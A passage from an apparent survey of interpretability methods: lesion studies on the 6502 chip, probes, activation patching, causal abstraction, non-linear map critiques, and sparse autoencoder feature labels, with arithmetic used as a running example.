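| Feucht and colleagues | The sum before conversion to a month, weekday or hour | Circles with periods suited to base 10 | Adds first, then converts; conversion unexplained | 28 neurons in one MLP do most of the addition |
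| *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* | Remainders of the inputs and the sum | Remainders that a probe can read | No reliable extension to longer numbers | Outside the scope of the test |

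## How a claim of reference is tested in a neural network

Researchers can find out how much an experiment on a network can reveal by first trying similar experiments on a machine that people already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017) did this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* with the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, in an early Atari games console.

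### A chip whose registers are known

An earlier team had dissolved the casing of several 6502 chips, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. Their simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at every moment. Engineers also know what the parts are for. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. If the instruction is to add, an arithmetic unit adds the contents of two registers using a row of one-digit binary adders. A good method of analysis should lead towards this description of how the chip works.

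Jonas and Kording treated the chip as neuroscientists treat a brain. They used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its "behaviours" and simulated ten seconds of each. The simulation ran too slowly for anyone to play, so they studied only how the games started up.

The researchers first damaged the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Damaging any one of another 200 stopped two games, and any one of another 186 stopped only one. Damaging any of the remaining transistors, a little under half, made no difference. Transistors form parts such as adders, which have no connection with any particular game, but someone who didn't know this might conclude that she had found the transistors for Donkey Kong.

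When Jonas and Kording damaged a chip, they could see only whether a picture appeared. They suggest that the damage would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetical operation. An engineer who breaks the carry line of a three-switch adder learns much more, because she can choose the sums and compare each wrong answer with the numerals.

Jonas and Kording also measured how often each transistor switched on at each brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly "tuned" to brightness, meaning they switched on more often at some levels than at others. Jonas and Kording plotted five of these and knew that none directly controlled a pixel's brightness, so the claim that any of the five refers to brightness would have been false even though it fit the data. The tuning probably arose because both brightness and switching changed from one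 stage of the game to the next.

Correlations between transistors were no more helpful. Among 64 transistors, most pairs showed little or no correlation, as if each transistor switched independently, but the number that switched on together did not fit independent switching. Recordings from real neurons show the same combination, and neuroscientists often hope to learn from it how neurons interact, but in the chip it gave no clue to what the transistors were doing.

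Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns and compared them with 25 known signals. One pattern closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. These findings were correct, but they did not explain how the chip processes information. Another method estimated which regions influence which others. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where results collect, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

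Jonas and Kording had complete data and could run any experiment they liked. They think the most obvious help would have been a better theory, since anyone who knew that the chip contained adders could have looked for them. They say someone who understood binary notation and could control the inputs to a single part of the chip might be able to find an adder. That person would start with a claim such as "the output of this part refers to the sum of the numbers in these two registers" and try to prove it wrong. Researchers who study arithmetic in neural networks often work this way.

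### Reading a number with a probe

Suppose a researcher thinks some activation in a network refers to the first sum in problems such as (2 + 3) + 1. To train a probe, she runs the network on many problems and records the activation each time. She labels each recording with the first sum (five for the problem above) and adjusts the probe until its outputs match the labels. Then she tests the probe on recordings it was not trained on. If it still gives the right sums, the activation contains enough information to work them out.

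A probe can extract a sum from a network that does not use the sum, or that has not added anything. For example, a probe could be connected to the six switches of two three-switch registers before the adder has run. The probe multiplies the digits of each numeral by 4, 2 and 1 and adds the results. For 010 and 011 it gets 2 + 2 + 1, which is five. It will be right about every pair, but only because the probe itself does the addition. This probe is linear, which means that it only multiplies each entry by a fixed number and adds up the results. More complicated probes can do more of the computation themselves.

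A complicated probe can also succeed by memorizing which label goes with which input. Hewitt and Liang introduced *control tasks* in 2019 to detect this. The researcher replaces the real labels with random ones, so that 2 + 3 might get the label eleven and 4 + 3 the label two, and trains the same kind of probe on them. The random labels follow no rule, so the probe can get them right only by memorizing them. If it does almost as well on random labels as on the real sums, its success is weak evidence that the network encodes the sums.

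The probe on the six switches would pass this check. It has too few adjustable numbers to memorize random labels for 64 pairs, yet it gets all 64 real sums right. A control task can therefore expose a probe that memorizes, but not one that does the addition itself. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) list control tasks among several proposals for dealing with powerful probes. Another is to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity. In their view, researchers never settled how complex a probe should be.

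Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that between 2016 and 2019 researchers built a rich catalogue of the information present in activations. They add that the field still needs to consider carefully what anyone can conclude from its presence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on causality and interpretability claims, that a successful probe shows only that a quantity is *decodable* from a layer, which is a claim about correlation. Something in an earlier layer might affect both the activation and the network's behaviour, much as the stage of the game probably affected both the transistors and the screen. They also cite a case in which a linear probe was accurate, but changing the activation in the direction the probe had found did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

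### Exchanging a state between runs

To find out whether the network uses an activation, the researcher has to change it. One way is to replace it with an activation from another run, which is called an *interchange intervention* or *activation patching*.

To test whether an activation refers to the first sum in a problem, a researcher runs the network on (2 + 3) + 1 and on (4 + 3) + 1. The first sums are 5 and 7, and the answers are 6 and 8. She then runs the first problem again, but replaces the activation with the one from the second problem and lets the network finish. If the activation refers to the first sum, the network should add 1 to 7 and answer 8, even though its input is still (2 + 3) + 1.

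An answer of 8 would show that later parts of the network depend on the activation, which a probe cannot show. But it would not yet show that the activation refers to the first sum. If it referred to the first *number*, the exchange would replace two with four, and (4 + 3) + 1 is also 8. If it referred to the final answer, the exchange would simply bring in the 8 from the other run. A better choice for the other run is (1 + 6) + 5, where these possibilities lead to different answers:

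| What the activation refers to | Effect of the exchange | New answer to (2 + 3) + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The first number | one replaces two | 5 |
| The second number | six replaces three | 9 |
| The first sum | seven replaces five | 8 |
| The final answer | twelve replaces six | 12 |
| Nothing the network uses | none | 6 |

Feucht and colleagues reasoned in a similar way when they moved activations between sums and questions about months.

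A researcher can predict the 8 from a claim about numbers alone, without knowing how the network encodes seven, so she can't learn the encoding from getting an 8. Replacing five with seven would change 101 to 111 in a binary machine and (2, 0) to (1, 2) in a machine with a three-position dial and a five-position dial, and both machines would output 8.

To test the notation, she can exchange only part of the state. Suppose she thinks that a network writes sums in decimal, with a separate part of the activation for each digit. She runs (20 + 14) + 1, where the first sum is 34, and (40 + 17) + 1, where it is 57. If she moves only the part for the tens digit from the second run to the first, 34 should become 54, and the answer should be 55. In other notations, exchanging a part of the numeral has different effects:

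| Notation | Part exchanged | First sum becomes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal | tens digit | 54 | 55 |
| Binary, seven switches | three left-hand switches | 50 | 51 |
| Residues, dials of nine and eleven | nine-position dial | 12 | 13 |
| Any of these | whole numeral | 57 | 58 |

With the dials, for example, 34 is (7, 1) and 57 is (3, 2). Replacing the first dial setting of 34 with that of 57 gives (3, 1), the numeral for twelve. Levy and Geva came close to this test when they moved the tens digit of 375 around its circle, but they calculated the new position instead of copying it from another run.

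Changing part of a network's state is risky because the result may be a mixed state that the network never reaches by itself. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute about this. Makelov and colleagues had warned that some interventions can activate "dormant pathways" and so give a false picture of the mechanism. Part of Wu and colleagues' reply was that an explanation found this way can still be good for predicting and controlling the network. But a researcher who wants to know which notation the network normally uses would still need to check that the mixed state resembles the one the network reaches when the first sum really is 54.

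Even a successful exchange fits more than one interpretation of the activation. Someone could claim that the activation refers to seven minus the first sum, and that the network subtracts this from seven before adding the last number. The activation would then refer to two when the first sum is five, and to zero when it is seven. This interpretation predicts the same answer for every exchange as the claim that the activation refers to the first sum. The adder with its labels swapped raises the same problem, and no experiment that only moves states between runs can solve it.

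Joshi and colleagues use the term *equivalence class* for a set of hypotheses that the available experiments cannot tell apart. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, exchanging digits can distinguish decimal from binary, but exchanging whole states cannot.

### Causal abstraction

One exchange tests one prediction. *Causal abstraction* is a theory of what it takes for all such predictions to hold together, so that we can say the network carries out a particular algorithm. It starts with a high-level model, which consists of variables and rules for how they depend on one another:

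```
first sum = a + b
answer    = first sum + c
```

A map then pairs states of the network with values of these variables. For example, it might pair certain activations in one layer with the value five for the first sum. The model is an abstraction of the network if a researcher gets the same result whether she changes the network and then applies the map, or applies the map and then makes the corresponding change in the model. In mathematical terms, intervening and mapping *commute*:

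```
model:     first sum is 5   -- set first sum to 7 -->    answer is 8
                ^                                            ^
                |  map                                       |  map
                |                                            |
network:   activation from  -- insert activation -->     output "8"
           (2 + 3) + 1         from (4 + 3) + 1
```

This is Cummins's picture of Tower Bridge with interventions added. His adding machine only has to match addition when it runs normally, but here the match has to survive interference with the steps in between. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the requirement as an equation:

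```
τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i))
```

*L* is the low-level system, here the network, and *H* is the high-level model. *Run* gives the final values of all the variables, τ maps network states to values in the model, and ω maps each intervention *i* on the network to the corresponding intervention on the model. The equation must hold for every intervention that ω covers. In practice, researchers try a sample of exchanges and report how often the network gives the answer that the model predicts, a score called the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

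In the simplest case, each variable in the model has its own group of neurons. But a trained network often spreads several quantities over the same neurons. Suppose two neurons carry information about the first sum *s* and the last number *c* in this form:

```
neuron 1 = s + 2c
neuron 2 = 2s − c
```

For (2 + 3) + 1 the two neurons have the values 7 and 9, and for (1 + 6) + 5 they have the values 17 and 9. Neither neuron refers to the first sum, *s*, and the second neuron has the same value in both runs even though *s* changes from five to seven. But the researcher can recover *s* by adding neuron 1 to twice neuron 2 and dividing by five. To exchange only the first sum, she calculates the values the neurons would have if *s* were seven and *c* were still one, and sets them to 9 and 13. In effect, she has rotated and rescaled the axes along which she describes the two neurons. Geiger and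 colleagues call this kind of change a *translation*.

One network had learned to decide whether two pairs of objects match. They match if the objects are the same in both pairs or different in both, so a pair of identical shapes matches a pair of identical faces. The natural algorithm is to compare the objects in each pair and then compare the two results. In earlier work, Geiger and others could not find separate groups of neurons for these intermediate results, but they did find the results after rotating the axes of a layer.

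On this account, a system implements a computation if the computation is a causal abstraction of the system after some permitted translation. Geiger and colleagues believe this captures an idea they find in Chalmers and others, that an implementation mirrors a causal structure. The components of a combinatorial-state automaton serve as the variables. They suggest that the account could also accommodate Rescorla's demand that content be part of the model, by allowing only interventions that change what some state represents.

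### What the theory implies for content

Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for saying that a state represents something in a given task. The state must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information to perform the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the thing. A probe can test whether the state carries the information, and an exchange can test whether the system uses it. The possibility of misrepresentation is harder to test.

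Imagine a network that gets nearly every problem right, but when the first two numbers are two and four, it enters the state it normally enters for a sum of seven, and so it answers 8 to (2 + 4) + 1. It seems natural to say that the state misrepresents the sum as seven, and that this explains the wrong answer. But one could also write a model whose first step is "add the two numbers, unless they are two and four, in which case give seven". This model matches the network exactly, and under it the state is correct.

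The example is a small-scale version of Kripke's quus, and Geiger and colleagues recognize the general difficulty: we can say that the network has made a mistake only if we prefer a simpler model that fits less well. They suggest we might prefer one because a larger system treats the answer as an error and corrects it, or because researchers who generally choose simpler algorithms make better predictions. These reasons go beyond the exchanges, from which an experimenter can show that the network treats 2 + 4 as it treats sums of seven, but not that it ought to do otherwise.

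Geiger and colleagues also take the contents of inputs and outputs for granted. If "2" at the input refers to two and "8" at the output refers to eight, we can use causal abstraction to work out what the states in between refer to. Causal abstraction does not explain why "2" refers to two. For a language model, one might look for that explanation in how people use numerals.

What counts as a state with content also depends on how loosely we can describe a system. Suppose a machine adds four numbers. One register holds the sum of the first two and another holds the total, but no register holds the sum of the last two. Subtracting the first register from the second would give this sum, so a translation can make it a variable of the machine. To "change" it, an experimenter would have to set the second register to the first sum plus some new number. Geiger and colleagues discuss a circuit with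 the same structure in their comparison task. They are willing to say that it implements the algorithm that compares each pair separately, but grant that many people would feel it doesn't really do so.

### When the map does the work

Linear translations, such as rotations, are fairly simple. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, then, under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. Their result concerns exchanges, which are experiments where the replacement states come from other runs.

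The other assumptions are fairly modest. The possible inputs must form a list, which may be infinite. Different inputs must leave the network in different states at every layer. Every layer must have states that lead to each possible output. The network must also be large enough, and its layers suitably ordered, to hold the algorithm's variables.

Sums illustrate the idea behind the result. If (2 + 3) + 1 leaves the network in a state that no other input produces, we can work out the input from the state. We can then map this state to "first sum five", even if the network hasn't added anything. The map must also specify which state the network enters when we replace only the first sum. Without limits on the map, we can pick any state that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts, and the assumptions guarantee that there is one. Deviant notations are an older form of the same trick, in which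 the notation already contains the answer the machine was supposed to compute.

Sutter and colleagues then looked for such maps in practice. They trained a small network to compare two pairs, and tried to match it to algorithms using maps of increasing complexity. With linear maps, the match became much worse in the third layer, which might suggest that the relevant variables were no longer there. With a non-linear map, itself a neural network, the match was almost perfect in every layer. The most complex map still reached an accuracy above 80% on untrained networks with random settings.

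Sutter and colleagues' second experiment used Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million adjustable settings. The models had to finish sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". In the proposed algorithm, the model first determines the order in which the names appear and then uses that order to choose a name. Only the two largest models learned the task, but the researchers found maps that matched the algorithm to models of every size, including those that could not do the task, and the match was perfect for models with random settings.

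The map can turn an untrained model's state into one that makes it output "Juana", even though the model has not learned to compute whom Kristi gave the mango to. In the same way, the probe on the six switches could add numbers that the machine had not added. High accuracy after an exchange is therefore good evidence about the network only if we know that the map has not computed the answer itself.

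In the comparison task, Sutter and colleagues failed to match the network to one algorithm, which first copies one of the objects and then does everything else in a single step. The accuracy stayed near 50% whatever kind of map they used. Further experiments suggested that their map was not powerful enough, since the network's states still seemed to contain the identity of that object. Geiger and colleagues point out that a map can be very hard to find even when it is known to exist.

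### Many explanations of one network

Another problem, besides complicated maps, is that one network can have many incompatible explanations. Méloux and colleagues found this in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their first example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler operations. Here are two of them:

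```
(a or b) and not (a and b)
(a and not b) or (b and not a)
```

The two algorithms give the same outputs but different intermediate results. For inputs of 1 and 1, both intermediate results are 1 in the first algorithm and 0 in the second. To know what a neuron in the middle of the network represents, we have to know which algorithm the network uses.

Méloux and colleagues followed two common strategies. In the first, a researcher finds a *circuit*, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then works out what its neurons represent. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. In the second, the researcher starts with an algorithm and looks for places in the network where exchanges have the effects the algorithm predicts. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including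 at least one for each algorithm.

Méloux and colleagues did not count an interpretation as new if it only swapped 0 and 1, so including swapped labels would add interpretations to these counts.

Increasing each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. No network had exactly one interpretation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match under the second.

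Méloux and colleagues found that training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. Larger models have to use the same neurons for many tasks, so they may also have fewer explanations. But when the researchers trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. They do not claim that their results carry over to language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem of multiple explanations to disappear at larger scales should show why.

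The results affect some claims of reference more than others. The XOR network's inputs and outputs stand for the same things in every explanation, and the explanations differ only over the states in between. Some of these differences are about location, since the same algorithm can fit several groups of neurons. The claim that "somewhere in this layer, the network represents whether both inputs are 1" is weaker than a claim about a particular neuron, but it is still false on some explanations.

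Méloux and colleagues consider whether we need a unique explanation. If the aim is to predict or control a network, several explanations may do equally well. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which make the same predictions. Accepting several explanations is reasonable for an engineer who wants to change a network's answers, but less satisfying for someone who wants to know whether a state refers to the first sum, because two explanations can predict all the same answers and still differ on what the state refers to.

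### Limits on the map and tests on new cases

Researchers commonly respond by allowing only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues give a reason beyond convenience. If a simple linear operation can recover a quantity from an activation, later parts of the network can probably recover it easily too. Sutter and colleagues found some support for linear maps in the largest Pythia model. Their most complex map matched the algorithm at every stage of training, even before the model had learned anything, while the linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model's performance improved.

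But linear maps are not a complete solution. Sutter and colleagues sometimes got higher accuracy with them than the model itself achieved on the task, so even a linear map may learn some of the task. Some networks also represent some things non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences in a form that no linear map can separate, although they knew of no such case for a causal variable in a large pretrained language model. Numbers represented as positions on a circle are an intermediate case. A linear map can find the plane containing the circle, and a researcher can exchange positions in that plane, but converting a position to a number takes a further, non-linear step.

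It also helps to test the map on cases that nobody used to construct it. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, and its accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees that some map fits a given set of inputs, but not that anyone can learn it from a few examples and extend it to the rest. For sums, a researcher could construct the map using only sums below fifty, then exchange states for larger sums. A map that works like a list would have no entry for a sum such as 57, but one that has captured the network's notation should predict the results of those exchanges.

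Geiger and colleagues make generalization central to their reply. They accept that, with unrestricted maps, a network implements every algorithm that Sutter and colleagues describe, and they keep this broad notion of implementation. But they argue that a claim of implementation can be true and still explain little. We almost always want to know what a system will do with inputs we haven't tried, and we can't learn that from a map that bears no relation to how the network itself works.

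Huang and colleagues studied models that had to say whether a price lay between two numbers. An experimenter can change the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira without changing the comparison. Huang and colleagues used linear maps to find the relevant variables inside a model, and could then predict how well it would do on such variants. The claim that a state refers to the result of the comparison would not have helped them predict performance with the new currency if it were true only of the prompts used to find that state.

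Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state explicitly which quantity they want to know, which changes to the network would reveal it, and which other hypotheses would fit the same evidence. Exchanging a state between two sums is evidence that the state affects the answer under the conditions tested. It does not show that the state is the only place the network keeps the first sum, or that the same state will matter when the numbers are longer or written as words.

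A failure on new cases can also be hard to interpret. If a map fails for sums above fifty, the researcher may have fitted it too closely to the smaller sums, or the network may represent larger sums differently. To find out which, she can try building a second map from the larger sums and comparing it with the first. If the same kind of map works equally well on an untrained copy of the network, she has learned more about her map than about how the network adds.

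## What a content label on part of a model explains

In the tests on sums, researchers already knew which number they were looking for. People who study whole language models often start without such a hypothesis. They split the network's activations into parts, look at what makes each part active, and give it a content description such as "the number two" or "the Golden Gate Bridge".

### How researchers extract and label features

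A language model represents more things than its activations have entries, so it has to spread them over shared entries. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, give this as the likely reason why so many single neurons respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small separate network that researchers train to untangle the mixture. It turns an activation *x* into a longer list *z* and then tries to rebuild *x* from *z*:

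```
z  = σ(x · W_enc + b_enc)
x̂  = z · W_dec + b_dec
```

Training adjusts the *W*s and *b*s, and the function σ makes most entries of *z* zero. Each entry of *z* is a *feature*. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes an autoencoder for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million features, of which only about 100 were active at a time.

The zeros are essential because, as *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, an autoencoder with no limit on active features could copy the activation into the first part of its list, leave the rest empty, and learn nothing. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to add a penalty proportional to the total size of the entries in *z*. Suppose an activation is (3, 4), and three features can add multiples of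 these patterns to it: (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0.6, 0.8) for C. The autoencoder can rebuild the activation exactly from 3 of A and 4 of B, or from 5 of C. The sizes add up to 7 with A and B but only 5 with C, so the penalty is lower for C alone.

The features come without labels, so a person or a language model looks at the passages on which a feature is most active and summarizes what they have in common. On Neuronpedia, an online platform for inspecting features, the default labels come from GPT-4o-mini, according to *SAEExplainer* (2026). *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes one feature as "structured mathematics" because its strongest tokens include "matrix", "rows" and "theta", but explicitly does not claim that the feature is responsible for the model's reasoning.

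The part of an image where a feature is most active can be misleading about what activates it. In one example from *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), a "despair" feature was most active on a patch of floor, but a heap of spilled pills elsewhere in the image caused the activation. A single summary can also miss some of a feature's triggers, so *SAGE* (2025) treats each label as a hypothesis and tests it on new inputs.

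Most scores for labels measure how well a label predicts when its feature will be active. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) calls this "entirely correlational" and contrasts it with tests that change the feature and check whether the label predicts the effect. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that automatically generated labels can score highly even on random structure.

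Liu and Deng separate what makes a feature active from what it adds to the activation when active. Labels based on the passages that activate a feature describe only the first. To study the second, they looked at the ten tokens whose scores each feature raised most. They counted a feature as semantic if these tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. On average, 24% of features passed this test in the smaller of two Gemma-2 models and 26% in the larger. These percentages depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose. A feature that fails the test may still be useful, for example by changing which tokens an attention head attends to.

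### A feature that is active on "2"

Suppose a researcher finds a feature that is active on the token "2". It might stand for the numeral, for the quantity, for any number that ends in 2, or for second place in a list. She can try other inputs to find out which:

| Input | The numeral "2" | The quantity two | A number ending in 2 | Second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "two" in "two plus three" | inactive | active | active | inactive |
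| "II" in "II + III" | inactive | active | active | inactive |
| "1 + 1" | inactive | active | active | inactive |
| "12" | depends on the tokens | inactive | active | inactive |
| "second" in "the second door" | inactive | inactive | inactive | active |

The researcher can use "two" and "II" to test whether a feature represents the quantity two or the numeral "2", but of these inputs only "12" lets her distinguish the quantity from the last digit. If the model splits "12" into "1" and "2", a feature for the numeral will be active there too, so she should also try "twelve". She also has to check the context, because "II" marks a place in a sequence in "Elizabeth II" and "second" is a unit of time in "wait a second".

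"1 + 1" is a harder test because the model has to do the sum. A feature for the quantity two can become active only after the layers that add the numbers, so inactivity in an earlier layer is not evidence against that interpretation. The feature may also respond to both "two" and "the second door", in which case none of the four labels is right.

The researcher should also check the effects. Suppose she finds the matching feature for four, switches off the feature for two, and activates the one for four in its place. Each interpretation predicts a change in a suitable task:

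| If the feature stands for | Task | Normal answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| The numeral "2" | copy "Room 2" | Room 2 | Room 4 |
| The quantity two | two plus three | 5 | 7 |
| A number ending in 2 | 12 + 3 | 15 | 17 |
| Second place | name the second of pear, plum, fig, lime | plum | lime |

If the feature stands for the quantity, the exchange should not affect 12 + 3, where the feature was inactive. If the feature is active on all the right inputs but exchanging it never changes a sum, the model may be using some other state to add.

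Real models are more complicated than this table. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) found that in Qwen2.5-Math, digits and English number words have nearly parallel layouts but go through separate channels. So a feature that is active on "2" but not on "two" could still stand for the quantity within the digit channel. The same numbers also occupied different regions in quantity contexts than in multiplication contexts, so one feature might cover only some uses of two.

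*Convergent Evolution* complicates the last-digit interpretation. It reports that many kinds of model develop number features that repeat every ten numbers, but that a linear probe can sort numbers by their last digit in only some of these models. Such sorting requires a pattern that recurs at 2, 12 and 22, but even with that pattern, the groups of numbers that share a last digit may overlap. Training on sums whose numbers span several tokens was one of the things that produced separable groups, but training on sums with single-token numbers did not.

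### What the right label leaves out

Suppose every test supports the label "the quantity two". The researcher can predict that the exchange will make the model answer seven to "two plus three", but she still doesn't know how the model gets from two and three to five.

If a network places the numbers from 0 to 9 around a circle, an autoencoder might describe the circle with ten features, one for each number. The labels on all ten features could be correct, but a list of them would not show that the numbers lie on a circle, let alone whether the network used the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

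Two features with the same label can also have different effects within the architecture. A feature active at one position can change what the next layer's attention heads attend to from that position, and how strongly later positions attend to it. Liu and Deng calculate both effects from the network's weights, and neither effect has to correspond to a recognizable word.

The choice of autoencoder also affects the labels. The known problems that Barez and colleagues list include duplicated features and features that change when training starts from different random settings. A larger autoencoder may also split a feature such as "two" into "two in dates" and "two in recipes".

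Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think that splitting looks like a failure only if you assume that a network has one true set of parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without treating one level as the real one. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. This is reasonable, but some divisions can still be better than others. If later layers treat a two in a date and a two in a recipe the same way, a single feature for both explains more simply what those layers do than separate features would.

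Researchers use "feature" both for a vehicle, such as a direction in the activations, and for the content it carries, such as the number two. Knowing which contents a model represents may not tell a researcher which vehicles carry them, and vice versa.

Williams and colleagues think that philosophical theories of content can suggest experiments. Someone who thinks content depends on information will look for activations that vary with a number. Someone who thinks it depends on a match between relations inside the system and relations outside it will compare the layout of all the number states with the order of the numbers, as *The Representational Geometry of Number* does. The adder with swapped labels is a reason for caution about this comparison, because an ordered layout matches the order just as well when reversed.

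### Information, use and usability

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposed three conditions for saying that a state represents something: information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. Geiger and colleagues adopted these conditions, which Harding also turned into tests.

For information, she asks whether a probe can predict the property from the activation on unseen inputs. The probe's average error sets a minimum for how much information is there:

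```
I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)
```

*H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about a property *Z* before observing the activation *h*, and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If *Z* is a whole number from zero to seven and all eight values are equally likely, the initial uncertainty is 3 bits. If a probe predicts *Z* from *h* with an average loss of 0.5 bits, at most 0.5 bits of uncertainty remain, so the activation carries at least 2.5 bits about the number.

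To test for use, an experimenter removes some of this information and sees whether the system does worse. Harding requires the change to make every plausible probe less certain, because nobody knows exactly how later layers read the activation. She suggests counting a probe as plausible only if it is linear and no larger than necessary. The change must also leave the rest of the activation alone. For example, a model may give "waves" a higher probability than "wave" in "The man with the children … at us" because it represents both the number of each noun and the structure of the sentence. An experimenter who damages both can't tell which loss made the model do worse.

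Removing all information about a quantity also removes the information about whether it is even. A researcher could instead make the state for two ambiguous between two, four, six and eight. If the model then gets sums wrong but still distinguishes odd from even, it was using the exact quantity for the sums.

Harding includes misrepresentation as a condition because she wants to explain failures as well as successes. In her example, the language model BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. If that is right, changing the relevant state so that it marks a noun should correct the error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions close to Harding's on information and use but drops the one on misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain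 anything. It also objects that her account makes representation relative to a task. Harding deliberately accepts this, because it lets her test claims about models without first settling whether the models' words refer to the world.

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compare how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation. They ask whether a state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system uses it. A rat's brain may hold precise details of the texture of a maze's walls that don't help it find the way out. Signals from the retina contain an object's identity, which is very useful, but the brain has to process them further before it can easily read that identity.

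Many disagreements about labels come from different conceptions of what it takes to represent something. On the loosest conception, any state that varies with something represents it. A feature that is active on "2" then represents the numeral, the quantity and everything else that reliably accompanies it, and it can't misrepresent any of them. On a stricter conception, the information must suit some task and be easy to decode. On the strictest, the state must affect what the system does. Baker and colleagues do not rank these conceptions, because each serves different research. For instance, engineers who want to reuse a model's activations for a new task need usable information, whether or not the original model used it.

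Even evidence that a system uses a state can fail to settle what the state represents. Baker and colleagues point out that researchers still dispute the content and format of the states that make a frog snap at prey. Similarly, a researcher could show that a model needs some feature for addition without learning whether the feature represents a quantity or a last digit, or in what notation.

### From concepts to propositions

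Even a correct label such as "two" is only a word, so it doesn't express a full claim. A model with this feature active might represent that a box contains two eggs, or that it doesn't, or it might aim for the box to contain two eggs. Chalmers calls such states *propositional attitudes*. A proposition is something that can be true or false, and an attitude is a stance towards it, such as believing or wanting. He thinks people who want to understand AI systems need to know both the proposition and the attitude, since a system that represents a dangerous outcome as having happened is very different from one that aims to bring it about.

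He proposes *thought logging*, which would record a system's most important attitudes as they occur. He allows for simple "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat could have, so that researchers can work on this without first deciding whether machines have minds. A log for a kitchen robot might contain these entries:

```
judgment (probability 0.9):  the box contains two eggs
goal:                        the box contains six eggs
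```

Chalmers thinks sparse autoencoders could help because they can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. But he lists several weaknesses. The Golden Gate Bridge feature also responds to other bridges. A feature for sycophancy is active when the model flatters people, but the model could flatter people without having any concept of flattery. And a list of active concepts doesn't show how they combine. He mentions work by Feng and colleagues that detects when a model has linked a name to a country, as in "Greg lives in Italy", but considers it far from a general method.

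Interpretability researchers have already looked for something like beliefs. Williams and colleagues describe studies in which researchers used probes to read from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and treated the result as what the model believed. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann replied that the probes did not generalize well, and that a state must also guide the system's behaviour to count as a belief. Later researchers built new datasets and intervened on the states to answer these objections.

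Chalmers also considers the objection that a complete account of a model's algorithm would make explanations by content unnecessary. He grants that an algorithmic explanation will often predict better, but people may be unable to follow it, it may miss general patterns, and it will not give the system's reasons. "It fetched four eggs because it wanted six and took the box to contain two" gives a reason, and the same reason could apply to robots with quite different circuits. This fits his earlier position that explanations by content are useful but are not recipes. Their value still depends on whether they are true of the system, and a model's own account is not enough to show that. Chalmers warns that models' written reasoning often does not reflect the processes behind their answers.

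### When a label is enough

To detect a topic, a researcher needs to know only when a feature is active. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* found small but consistent differences in average activation between two classes of examples, each about 0.1 and spread over many features. Someone building a detector from such features would do well to combine several, but would not need to know what the model does with them. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* defends sparse autoencoders for a similar purpose, finding concepts that researchers had not thought of.

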